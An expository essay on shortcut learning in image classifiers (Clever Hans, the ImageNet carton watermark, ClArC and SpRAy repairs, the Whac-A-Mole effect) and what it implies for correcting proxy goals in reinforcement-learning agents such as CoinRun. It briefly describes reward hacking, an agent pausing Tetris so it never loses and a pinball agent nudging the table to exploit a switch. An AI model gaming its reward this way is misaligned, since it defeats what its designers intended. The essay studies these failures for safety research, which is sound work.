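# What repairing known shortcuts in image classifiers implies for correcting learned proxy goals

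## Shortcuts in classifiers and proxy goals in agents

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "goldfish" or "carton". Engineers train a neural network on a large set of labelled pictures, adjusting it until its labels agree with the given ones, and then test it on pictures it has not seen. Training favours correct labels regardless of how the network arrives at them, so a network can score well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that merely tends to occur with the label. Engineers have caught many classifiers doing this and know several ways to repair them. AI agents, which choose actions rather than labels, can go wrong in a way that looks similar. Training can leave an agent with a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Researchers have much less experience correcting such agents, so the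 classifier repairs are an obvious place to look for what that will require.

The classifier's failure is nicknamed after Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people examined him in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, traced the answers to the questioners. They tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped when they relaxed. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. The questioners did not know they were giving a cue, and ordinary performances would not have revealed that Hans relied on it, because it was present at all of them.

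Some classifiers recognize an object by something that often appears with it in the training photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of about ten thousand photographs, that scored very well on horses. They computed which parts of each picture contributed most to its answer. For many horses it was the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

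ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many vision systems, contains a larger case. Many training pictures in its "carton" class (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. According to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), the characters name a carton factory or a contact person there, and the watermarks probably came with the pictures from the web. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which is kept for testing, has the watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used network, labels 48% of those pictures correctly, compared with 76% across all thousand classes. The wording of the watermark hardly matters, since models still shifted towards "carton" when Li and colleagues laid different text (the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated) over the validation pictures.

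The watermark shortcut, which people at first thought was limited to cartons, affects other classes too. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, ran twenty popular ImageNet networks on pictures with and without random watermarks and found that classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also respond to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes did.

The watermark and the source tag are *artifacts*, features of the data that correlate with the label but have no bearing on it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as "watermark, therefore carton", that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. A difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use is called *distribution shift*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small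 network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). People would immediately choose shape, but they would be relying on knowledge that isn't in the training pictures.

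This also means somebody has to decide what counts as an artifact. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, say that the decision often depends on what one expects of the model and on expert knowledge of the field. The source tag is clearly an artifact. But for some pictures the horse classifier also relied on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, and whether a hurdle is fair evidence of a horse depends on what the classifier is for.

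### The coin at the end of the level

Agents usually learn by *reinforcement learning*. The designers write a reward function that scores what happens as the agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total score. The best-known demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal this way uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin.

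Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels where its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot, without training it on such levels. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This happened consistently when they repeated the training from different random starting points. An agent that could not see the coin would sometimes bump into it by accident, so they also worked out how often such an agent would miss it. Their agent missed it less often than that, so the coin may still have influenced it slightly.

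"Get to the end of the level" is too coarse a description of the agent's goal, because its two trained parts had learned different goals. The *actor*, which picks the moves, had learned to move right. The *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and whose estimates steer the actor's training, had learned to value the end wall. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got there.

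A *proxy goal* is a goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training, but different behaviour elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there. The definition needs a test for competence because an incompetent agent also earns a low reward. Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities of the path τ that the agent follows in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability averaged over agents pursuing various goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over "devices", which are mechanisms with fixed responses and no goal. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the intended reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the agent's paths.

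They checked the definition in a small grid world, using paths they had constructed. Under the definition, a path heading for the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a path from a policy that had only memorized its route had a probability of 0.07. They concede that the definition has little practical use beyond this, because the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun, the judgement that the agent "pursues" the right-hand end is based on watching the agent and on tests like the permeable wall.

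The failure requires only that training be varied enough to produce real skill, and that some proxy correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to prefer the proxy when it is simpler to learn or supplies feedback more often than the intended goal. In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because colour and shape had always appeared together in the agent's training, as position and shape had for the stars and moons.

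### A wrong cue, a wrong goal, a wrong reward

Discussions of these failures often group together cases with different causes. The carton classifier uses the wrong cue to give an answer. The CoinRun agent has the wrong goal even though its training reward was correct, since the designers wanted it to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so. In *reward hacking*, by contrast, the reward or the environment is flawed, and the agent earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it never lost, instead of learning to play. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an agent that played Atari Pinball without using the flippers. It brought the ball near a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely without triggering the tilt mechanism.

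Langosco and colleagues note in a footnote that an agent's score can distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong reward. The pinball agent scores very well under the reward function it trained on, while the CoinRun agent scores badly under its own once the coin has moved. This distinction matters for repair. If the reward is correct, training in more varied situations should count against the proxy goal, because pursuing the proxy will lose points in some of them. If the reward is wrong, more training under it just makes the agent better at the exploit.

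The literature does not always separate shortcuts from reward hacking. Lapuschkin and colleagues list the pinball trick beside the horse tag as a strategy that ordinary scores fail to reveal, and Geirhos and colleagues describe reward hacking as the use of shortcuts in the reward function. The two are similar in that the system meets the scoring criterion without doing what was intended. But some of the evidence about repairing agents, particularly from experiments that train against a *monitor* (a program or model that reads an agent's output during training and flags unwanted behaviour), concerns reward hacking, and applying it to proxy goals requires a further argument.

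### The comparison, item by item

The comparison between classifiers and agents comes from the research on goal misgeneralization itself. Langosco and colleagues write that the problem can resemble supervised learning (training on labelled examples) when models use unreliable features, because both work in training conditions and fail outside them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call goal misgeneralization similar to shortcut learning, with the emphasis on shortcut *reward functions* where others emphasize shortcut policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. On their reading, the agent behaves as though it had replaced the intended reward function with another that calls for much the same behaviour in training. These remarks concern how the two failures arise. Whether the repairs correspond as well is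 a further matter, and the items line up like this:

| Classifier | Agent |
| --- | --- |
| Artifact: the watermark on cartons | Proxy: the right-hand end, where the coin always sits |
| Shortcut: "watermark, therefore carton" | Proxy goal: "get to the right-hand end" |
| Artifact-free image: a carton with no watermark | Distinguishing situation: a level with the coin elsewhere |
| Augmentation: watermarks on pictures of every class | Added training situations: more levels with the coin elsewhere |

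*Augmentation* means adding altered copies of the training pictures. Anders and colleagues add the artifact to pictures of all classes, so that it no longer indicates any one class and the network has to use other features. Once the training set includes a watermarked goldfish, classifying watermarked pictures as cartons lowers accuracy. The equivalent for an agent is a *distinguishing situation*, a training situation in which pursuing the proxy goal lowers reward under the intended goal.

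Abdel Sadek and colleagues define when a level distinguishes the intended goal R from a proxy R′. Let V_R(π, θ) be the expected reward of policy π in level θ under goal R. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes V_R′ there also maximizes V_R. Every CoinRun training level is non-distinguishing, so training does not select against an agent that runs to the end as well as possible. A level is *distinguishing*, by a margin C, if at least one policy that maximizes V_R′ falls more than C short of the best achievable V_R. The definition requires only one such policy because another may happen to get the coin on its way to the end. Langosco and colleagues found that mixing in levels with a randomly placed coin reduces the failure, though how many such levels are needed is a separate question.

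The bottom two rows of the table depend on the added training data being labeled or rewarded correctly. A goldfish with a watermark pasted on it is still plainly a goldfish, so the image keeps its original label. For an agent, an added training situation helps only if the reward is correct in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, which they say mirrors the assumptions of work on classifiers, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just such corner cases. This assumption is safe for a coin in a video game, but it could cause serious problems for an agent whose job is hard to score.

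### What the classifier repairs would predict

If the comparison holds, the experience with classifiers suggests three things about agents, none of them encouraging.

A *patch*, a repair aimed at one known flaw, fixes only the cue that people have discovered. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) makes this point about classifiers, since real data contain several shortcuts and any set of edits covers only some of them. Another game from Langosco and colleagues suggests what the equivalent would be for an agent. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Designers who knew about CoinRun and varied the positions of objects would not have prevented this.

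A patch that reduces reliance on one shortcut may also increase reliance on another, which Li and colleagues call the *Whac-A-Mole effect*. An agent that behaved the same way would stop running to the right and start pursuing something else that still correlated with the coin, and its designers might see only that the behaviour they had complained about was gone.

Finally, patches depend on people identifying the flaw. The method that Li and colleagues propose for removing several shortcuts at once must be given their number and types, and they cite a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some built-in assumption about which features to trust. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains that this is because two causal models can produce identical training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable. A person can at least see a watermark in an image. In CoinRun, the experimenters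 had planted the regularity themselves, but they still needed a permeable wall to find out whether the agent was seeking the wall or just moving right.

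## How an artifact is found, named and removed

Unlike the CoinRun experimenters, engineers with a finished image classifier usually don't know at first what is wrong with it. ImageNet contains millions of pictures, too many to inspect by hand, and even someone who inspected them all would not know which features the network uses. Anders and colleagues therefore start from the trained network. Their procedure, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), covers the whole repair, from finding a suspected artifact to correcting the classifier, and a person has to make decisions at almost every stage.

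### From one heatmap to a suspicious cluster

The first step is to find which parts of each picture the network used. Anders and colleagues do this with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which takes the network's score for a class and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. If the score for "garbage truck" is 8 and two neurons contributed 6 and 2, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. If the first of these got two thirds of its input from one neuron and one third from another, those two receive 4 and 2, and so on down to the pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the original score. Colouring the picture by these values gives a *heatmap*. In some pictures of garbage trucks, the bright area of the heatmap covers a watermark.

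A single heatmap may not show an artifact, because many pictures in the class may not contain it, and nobody can study thousands of heatmaps for each of a thousand classes. *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used in their work on the horse classifier, sorts the heatmaps into groups. It first scores the similarity of each pair, for example with exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more (σ sets how quickly). It then builds a graph that links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, and uses eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the graph, to give each heatmap a few coordinates that place strongly linked heatmaps close together. An engineer can plot these coordinates on a two-dimensional map, where each cluster is a group of pictures that the network classified in a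 similar way. A cluster far from the others is worth inspecting.

That still leaves a thousand maps, one per class. Anders and colleagues added a score, τ, that is high when a class's heatmaps form tight clusters far from one another, so engineers can start with the classes most likely to have a problem. They tested it on 103 ImageNet classes (the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 at random), after judging by eye which ones contained a likely artifact. A high τ was a strong sign of an artifact. Among the random and low-scoring classes, the ranking was little better than chance, and a low τ did not guarantee that a class was free of artifacts.

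They also tested SpRAy on artifacts they had planted. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit. In six of the ten cases the coloured examples separated clearly from the rest. The network for the digit 8 had learned the shortcut, since it often mistook coloured digits for 8s, but SpRAy did not reveal it.

Statistical outlier detection, though simpler, is a poor way to find pictures that contain an artifact. Anders and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. In one version they added a small patch to a quarter of the airplanes. In another they added the same patch to a tenth of all pictures and relabelled those as airplanes, as an attacker might do to plant a hidden trigger. An existing method that flags pictures whose internal representation is unusual for their class detected the relabelled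 pictures perfectly, but it did hardly better than chance on the patched airplanes. A frog labelled "airplane" looks very different from the other pictures in its class, while a patched airplane differs only by the patch. Artifacts are hard to find because they appear alongside genuine evidence for the same label, and the same is true of a proxy goal that coincides with the intended goal throughout training.

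### The cluster a person has to judge

SpRAy supplies candidates, and a person decides which of them are artifacts. Some are easy to judge. In the "laptop" class, the cluster that stood out most contained computer-drawn images of the same laptop lid, seen from the same angle on a white background, each with a different pattern on the lid. In "mountain bike", it contained pictures with a grey border and a watermark. In "stole" (a kind of shawl), one cluster showed stoles on mannequins, and the network relied heavily on the mannequin's head.

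The artifact in the "swimming trunks" class was harder to identify. Anders and colleagues divided the heatmaps into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much each contributed to τ. The top two clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the third consisted of bare male upper bodies, which they classed as an artifact. An engineer who automatically removed the most distinct cluster would have damaged the classifier and left the artifact in place. The score measures how different a group of pictures is, not whether the difference is legitimate.

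Even the judgment that bare torsos are an artifact is open to dispute, like the one about the hurdles in the horse pictures. Anders and colleagues hold that a bare torso should not indicate swimming trunks in any way, but someone sorting beach photographs might accept it as evidence, and clustering cannot settle the disagreement.

### Giving the artifact a direction

Once a person has named the artifact, the engineer needs a description of it that they can use to change the network. This is simple for a watermark, since they can cut it out of an affected picture and paste it onto others. A mannequin's head appears in different places and poses, so there is no fixed set of pixels to cut out.

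Anders and colleagues handle such cases with a *concept activation vector*, an idea from earlier work on interpreting networks. Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, its hidden vector. At a given layer, they collect the hidden vectors of pictures with and without the artifact and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, v, is the direction in which a picture's hidden vector moves when the picture gains the artifact. Both groups have to come from the same class. If the pictures with mannequins all showed stoles and the others all showed trucks, v would mostly capture the difference between stoles and trucks.

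How well the direction isolates an artifact depends on the examples used to find it. Another cluster in "stole" had rounded picture corners, but every picture in it also showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, so no choice of examples from that cluster could separate the corners from the stole. When Anders and colleagues removed the resulting direction at an early layer, the network relied less on the corners, as intended. When they removed it at a later layer, the main effect was that the network relied less on the stole, the object it is supposed to recognize.

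A similar problem arose with a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". The researchers hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars, but the direction they obtained also responded to uncovered ears, which tended to appear in the same pictures. When they applied it to photographs of women, it responded to long hair in one and a pearl necklace in another as if they were collars.

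The researchers also had to choose the layer in which to isolate an artifact. Simple artifacts that always occupy the same pixels, such as the laptop lid, were easiest to isolate near the input, and complex ones, such as the mannequin's head, were easiest deeper in the network. The researchers judged this partly from heatmaps showing whether the linear classifier was responding to the artifact.

### Retraining with the artifact, or projecting it out

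The most obvious repair is to delete the affected pictures and train again, but that also discards useful examples and requires a full training run. ClArC offers two alternatives that start from the existing network.

*Augmentative ClArC* (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to training pictures of every class and then trains the network a little further (fine-tuning). Engineers can paste the artifact into the pictures or add the direction v to the hidden vectors. If they add v, they freeze the layers up to the one where it is added, because further training could otherwise change the network's internal representation so that v no longer points at the artifact.

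If the test pictures also contain the artifact, a successful repair should lower accuracy, because the network has lost a cue that still worked there. To check whether the repair worked, Anders and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the ordinary test pictures with accuracy on a version in which every picture carried the artifact. Building that second test requires already knowing what the artifact is.

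In the 2020 experiments, the networks trained on partly coloured digits all scored about 99% on realistic test data. When every test digit was coloured, some fell as low as 10% because they gave the same answer for everything. After A-ClArC, all of them did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones. The ImageNet results were more mixed. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16, a widely used network, on 100 classes for ten passes through the data, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training without the added artifact. The repair clearly helped with the carton watermark and also helped with an overlay of puzzle-piece outlines in "jigsaw puzzle". With that overlay on every test picture, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network recovered to about 50%. The repair had little or no effect for the garbage-truck watermark and some small corner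 marks, mostly because the network had not depended on them much.

Anders and colleagues note that for many pictures in the jigsaw class, the puzzle outlines are the only feature that defines the class. A network that has learned to ignore the outlines is more robust when someone lays them over a photograph of a dog, but it may have lost its best way of recognizing jigsaw puzzles.

*Projective ClArC* (P-ClArC) involves no further training. It inserts a new layer that resets each hidden vector's position along the artifact direction to the average for clean pictures, and leaves everything else alone. If x is the hidden vector, v the artifact direction (scaled to length 1) and z the average hidden vector of pictures without the artifact, the new layer computes

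h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The term vvᵀx is the part of x that lies along v. The formula subtracts it and puts the corresponding part of z in its place.

Suppose a network has only two hidden activations and the artifact direction is v = (0, 1). A watermarked picture has activations x = (3, 4), and clean pictures average z = (2, 1). The repair subtracts the part of x along v, (0, 4), which leaves (3, 0). It then adds the part of z along v, (0, 1), which gives h(x) = (3, 1). The 3 is unchanged and the 2 in z has no effect because the repair only changes the part along v. A clean picture that starts at (5, 1) stays at (5, 1), so the repair should do little harm to clean pictures.

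The projection's weak point is its assumption that everything else the network needs lies at right angles to v. If the second number also encoded something useful, such as how box-like the object is, the projection would set that to the same value for every picture. This happened with the ears and the blue stole.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Coloured band-aids appear next to the lesion in only one class of its training data, a benign type of mole, so the network might call a cancer benign because of a band-aid. Adding the band-aid direction at a middle layer cut the average probability that the network gave to the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30. With the projection in place, that probability returned to 0.96. The researchers acknowledge that this test is somewhat circular, since it adds a direction and then removes the same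 one, so they also checked heatmaps of unaltered photographs. In those heatmaps, the projection worked best at a deeper layer, where it made the network rely less on the band-aids and more on the lesion.

P-ClArC worked less well on the face classifier, which was 94.02% accurate before the repair. Applied at the layer where it affected the collar most, it corrected 8.4% of the men the network had misclassified but caused errors on 0.4% of those it had classified correctly. For women the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. Because the network had been right about most faces, the new errors outnumbered the corrections and overall accuracy fell. The repair may have removed a cue that happened to work on the test set, or the direction may have been poorly estimated. We cannot tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

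Anders and colleagues point out that P-ClArC also cannot improve the network's performance in new conditions, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the network never learns to use other features. They value it partly as a diagnostic, since it gives a fairer estimate of how well a network performs without the artifact. Only A-ClArC pushes the network to learn other features, and which ones it learns is a separate problem.

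### When the exceptions are scarce

Anders and colleagues tested their own method, mostly on artifacts confined to a single class. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several repairs under harder conditions. They used five sets of pictures, four of them in two versions, for nine tests in all. In the harsher version of each, 98% of one class had the artifact and 98% of the other class lacked it. They trained a small network on 800 pictures, only 8 of which came from each *minority group*, meaning the pictures where the artifact points to the wrong class. They used another 200 pictures, with 2 from each minority group, to choose between repaired networks. The minority pictures are the classifier's equivalent of distinguishing situations, because relying on the shortcut there gives the wrong answer.

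Ordinary accuracy hid the problem almost completely. One of the sets, Squares, contains synthetic pictures in which the network has to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the artifact. The uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation pictures. Delzer and Bender also computed *average group accuracy*, which gives equal weight to each of the four combinations of class and artifact. It was 51.1% on a balanced test set, because the network got nearly all the majority pictures right and nearly all the minority pictures wrong.

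Most of the compared repairs need *group labels*, which state each picture's class and whether it has the artifact. P-ClArC, for example, needs them to compute the artifact direction. Group DRO, which trains hardest on the group where the network does worst, needs them for every picture. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) does not need them. It generates altered versions of a picture that change the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the network was relying on something irrelevant, and the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label.

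The table gives average group accuracy in percent on new pictures. The first four rows are the harsher versions, and the last is a small medical dataset with a naturally occurring artifact.

| Task (artifact) | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true group labels | P-ClArC, labels from SpRAy | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces (boldness of a watermark) | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 79.6 |
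| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 74.4 | no usable labels | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3 | 72.1 | no usable labels | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

With true labels, P-ClArC improved the average in all nine tests, but by less than two points on both versions of the blond-hair task. CFKD had the highest average in six of them. These figures don't confirm the claim that P-ClArC works without retraining, because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the network after inserting the projection.

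They see the need for group labels as a major obstacle to using these methods in practice. Labelling large datasets by hand quickly becomes infeasible, and they found no broadly applicable automatic alternative to SpRAy. SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares and much worse elsewhere. In the smiling task, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. For the blond-hair task, it produced nothing usable.

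Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never found the right groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps many times with different settings and drew the clusters by hand. They already knew what the artifact was, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced their labels.

CFKD uses a teacher instead of the labels. In the study, the teacher was another network, which the researchers had trained on balanced data. A real project would not have such data, because if it did, it could train its classifier on them directly. The researchers generated four altered versions of every picture, so a human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 for a set of 1,000 pictures. When CFKD failed to improve the milder version of the tumour task, the researchers could not tell why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether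 the altered tissue looked right.

Finally, the scarcity of minority pictures made it hard to choose which repaired network to keep. P-ClArC has to be run with many settings, including every possible layer, and the researchers kept the version with the best average group accuracy on the validation pictures. With two pictures in a minority group, getting one more right raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5, several times P-ClArC's real gain on the blond-hair task. On the milder version of that task, projecting at layer 1 scored best on the validation pictures, but layer 6 was actually best.

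This kind of noise probably also explains why P-ClArC did better on follicles with SpRAy's flawed labels than with the true ones. With true labels, the selected variant scored 76.6%, but another variant would have scored 81.1%. Delzer and Bender tested a single network design on two-class tasks with one intended artifact each, so the exact rankings may not hold elsewhere. The selection problem seems likely to be more general, because it comes from having very few examples in which the shortcut fails.

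### Artifacts that nobody suspected

In most of these tests, someone knew the artifact beforehand. Engineers usually don't, and the evidence on whether explanations help them is discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built datasets with chosen artifacts and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested whether three types of explanation would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know what to look for: feature attribution (which includes heatmaps), concept activation, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an answer. All three were ineffective, especially for artifacts that were not visible objects, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution could also suggest that a model relied on an artifact when it did not.

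*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may detect unknown artifacts, and it proposes a way to score different types of explanation on the same scale. The scoring compares explanations from a model that uses an artifact with explanations from one that does not. This can help in choosing an explanation method, but an engineer with a single suspect network has no artifact-free version to compare it with.

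SpRAy is a partial exception, because it compares heatmaps across a whole class and does not depend on someone noticing a problem in one of them. It found the laptop lids and the mannequin heads in a dataset that researchers had been using for years. It also found two features that Delzer and Bender had not planted. When they looked for the colour cast in the tumour images, SpRAy grouped together a few pictures with a black bar across them, which occurred in only one class. In the blond-hair task, it sorted the photographs by background colour. They could not measure how much the network relied on either feature, because nobody had labelled the pictures for them.

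## What a model relies on after one shortcut is removed

The black bars and background colours that SpRAy found in Delzer and Bender's pictures matter for repair as well as detection, because a network that loses one shortcut may switch to another artifact that is easier to use than the object itself. Li and colleagues measured how much repairing one shortcut shifts a network's reliance to another, which they named the Whac-A-Mole effect.

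### Two artifacts in one picture

Seeing such a shift requires images in which both artifacts are controlled. The UrbanCars dataset provides them by pasting cars cut from photographs onto other scenes, with a second object to the right of each car. The network must classify each car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a pickup truck or van. Most urban cars stand in a place such as an alley or crosswalk, next to a fire hydrant or street sign. Most country cars stand on a forest or field road, next to a cow, horse or sheep.

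The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of the training pictures, and they vary independently. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pictures. Only the background misleads in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%. *GRIT* (2025), a later study that uses the same kind of pictures, reports the corresponding counts as 3,610, 190, 190, and 10 of the 4,000 training pictures for each type of car.

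As in Delzer and Bender's tests, the rare groups hardly affect ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore also report three gaps, each measuring how many points lower a network's accuracy is on one of the rare groups than its ordinary accuracy. They chose not to rely on the more common measure, accuracy on the worst group, because it can't show which of the two shortcuts a network is using. The worst group is usually the one where both artifacts mislead.

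In the central experiment, a repair method gets labels for one artifact but not the other. This matches the situation of an engineer who has found one artifact but not yet noticed the next. The table shows the results for group DRO, which trains hardest on whichever labelled group the network handles worst. Accuracies are in percent and losses in points, all averaged over six runs.

| Labels given to group DRO | Ordinary accuracy | Loss when the background misleads | Loss when the object misleads | Loss when both mislead |
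| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard training) | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background only | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

(The figures for standard training vary by less than a point between experiments, because the researchers used only the permitted labels to choose when to stop training. The first row is the version for background labels.)

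Group DRO with background labels cut the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the accuracy lost to a misleading object rose from 11.3 points to 26.9. With object labels, the loss from a misleading object fell and the loss from a misleading background rose.

The patch still helped. On pictures where both artifacts mislead, the accuracy loss fell from 68.5 to 56.5 points, so the network got about 40% of them right instead of 29%. Li and colleagues tried four repair methods with labels for one artifact or the other, and all eight combinations reduced this loss. But the network also became about 17 points less accurate on pictures where only the object misleads. If the four kinds of picture were equally common, its average accuracy would be about 74.5% both before and after the repair. Whether the patch is worth using depends on how often the network will encounter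 odd backgrounds and how often it will encounter odd objects, which an engineer can't learn from the training set.

Stronger repairs caused larger shifts. The SUBG method discards training pictures until all the labelled groups are the same size. With only object labels, it raised the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds from 15.4 points to 60.2. DFR discards pictures in the same way but retrains only the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into a label. It raised the background loss only to 19.1, but the loss from misleading objects fell only from 11.0 to 8.6. Li and colleagues describe retraining the last layer as the more conservative choice when the pictures' other shortcuts are unlabelled.

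Labels for both artifacts mostly keep a model from replacing one shortcut with the other, but they are expensive. When SUBG uses both sets of labels, it has to cut every group to the size of the smallest. That leaves 80 of the 8,000 pictures, and its ordinary accuracy was only 71.1%.

Some methods guess which pictures contain a shortcut instead of using labels. EIIL, for example, guesses from a network that has trained only briefly, on the theory that networks learn shortcuts first. On UrbanCars, one extra pass through the training pictures before guessing changed which shortcut EIIL reduced and which it made worse. After one pass, the standard network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. When EIIL guessed at that point, the final network lost 4.2 points to misleading backgrounds and 24.7 to misleading objects. After two passes, both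 agreement figures were near 71%, and guessing then led to losses of 21.5 and 6.8 points, respectively.

### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds

UrbanCars is artificial, and its two artifacts are unusually strong. To study a shortcut that nobody planted, Li and colleagues returned to the carton watermark and built ImageNet-W, a copy of ImageNet's validation set with a translucent line of Chinese characters across the middle of every picture. They measure reliance on the watermark by how much accuracy changes when they add it. The *ImageNet-W gap* is the change over all thousand classes. The *carton gap* is the change on cartons alone, which is positive because the watermark helps there. Both would be zero for a network that ignored watermarks.

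An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes drops from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rises by 40 points. The size of the shift depends on the text. A string of simpler Chinese characters raised carton accuracy by 22 points, and English text raised it by 4 to 8 points.

To compare repairs, the researchers froze a trained ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer with each method. Standard retraining of that layer gives 76.39% ordinary accuracy and a carton gap of 30, so the carton gaps in the next table should be compared with 30, not 40. The texture loss is the drop in accuracy when a program repaints the pictures in the style of a painting, which keeps the outlines and replaces the surfaces. The background loss is the drop in accuracy when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own.

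| Pictures added when retraining the last layer | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Texture loss | Background loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −25.40 | +30 | 69.43 | 5.19 |
| Random watermarks | −5.78 | +14 | 69.31 | 5.34 |
| Repainted textures | −25.93 | +36 | 63.99 | 5.66 |
| Swapped backgrounds | −25.01 | +36 | 68.41 | 4.67 |

Adding random watermarks worked well against the watermark shortcut and had almost no effect on the others. Adding repainted textures or swapped backgrounds made the carton gap worse, because each weakened one cue and left the watermark as predictive as before. Repainting keeps outlines, so the watermark's characters stay legible and sometimes stand out more. Swapping backgrounds keeps the carton, including the watermark on top of it.

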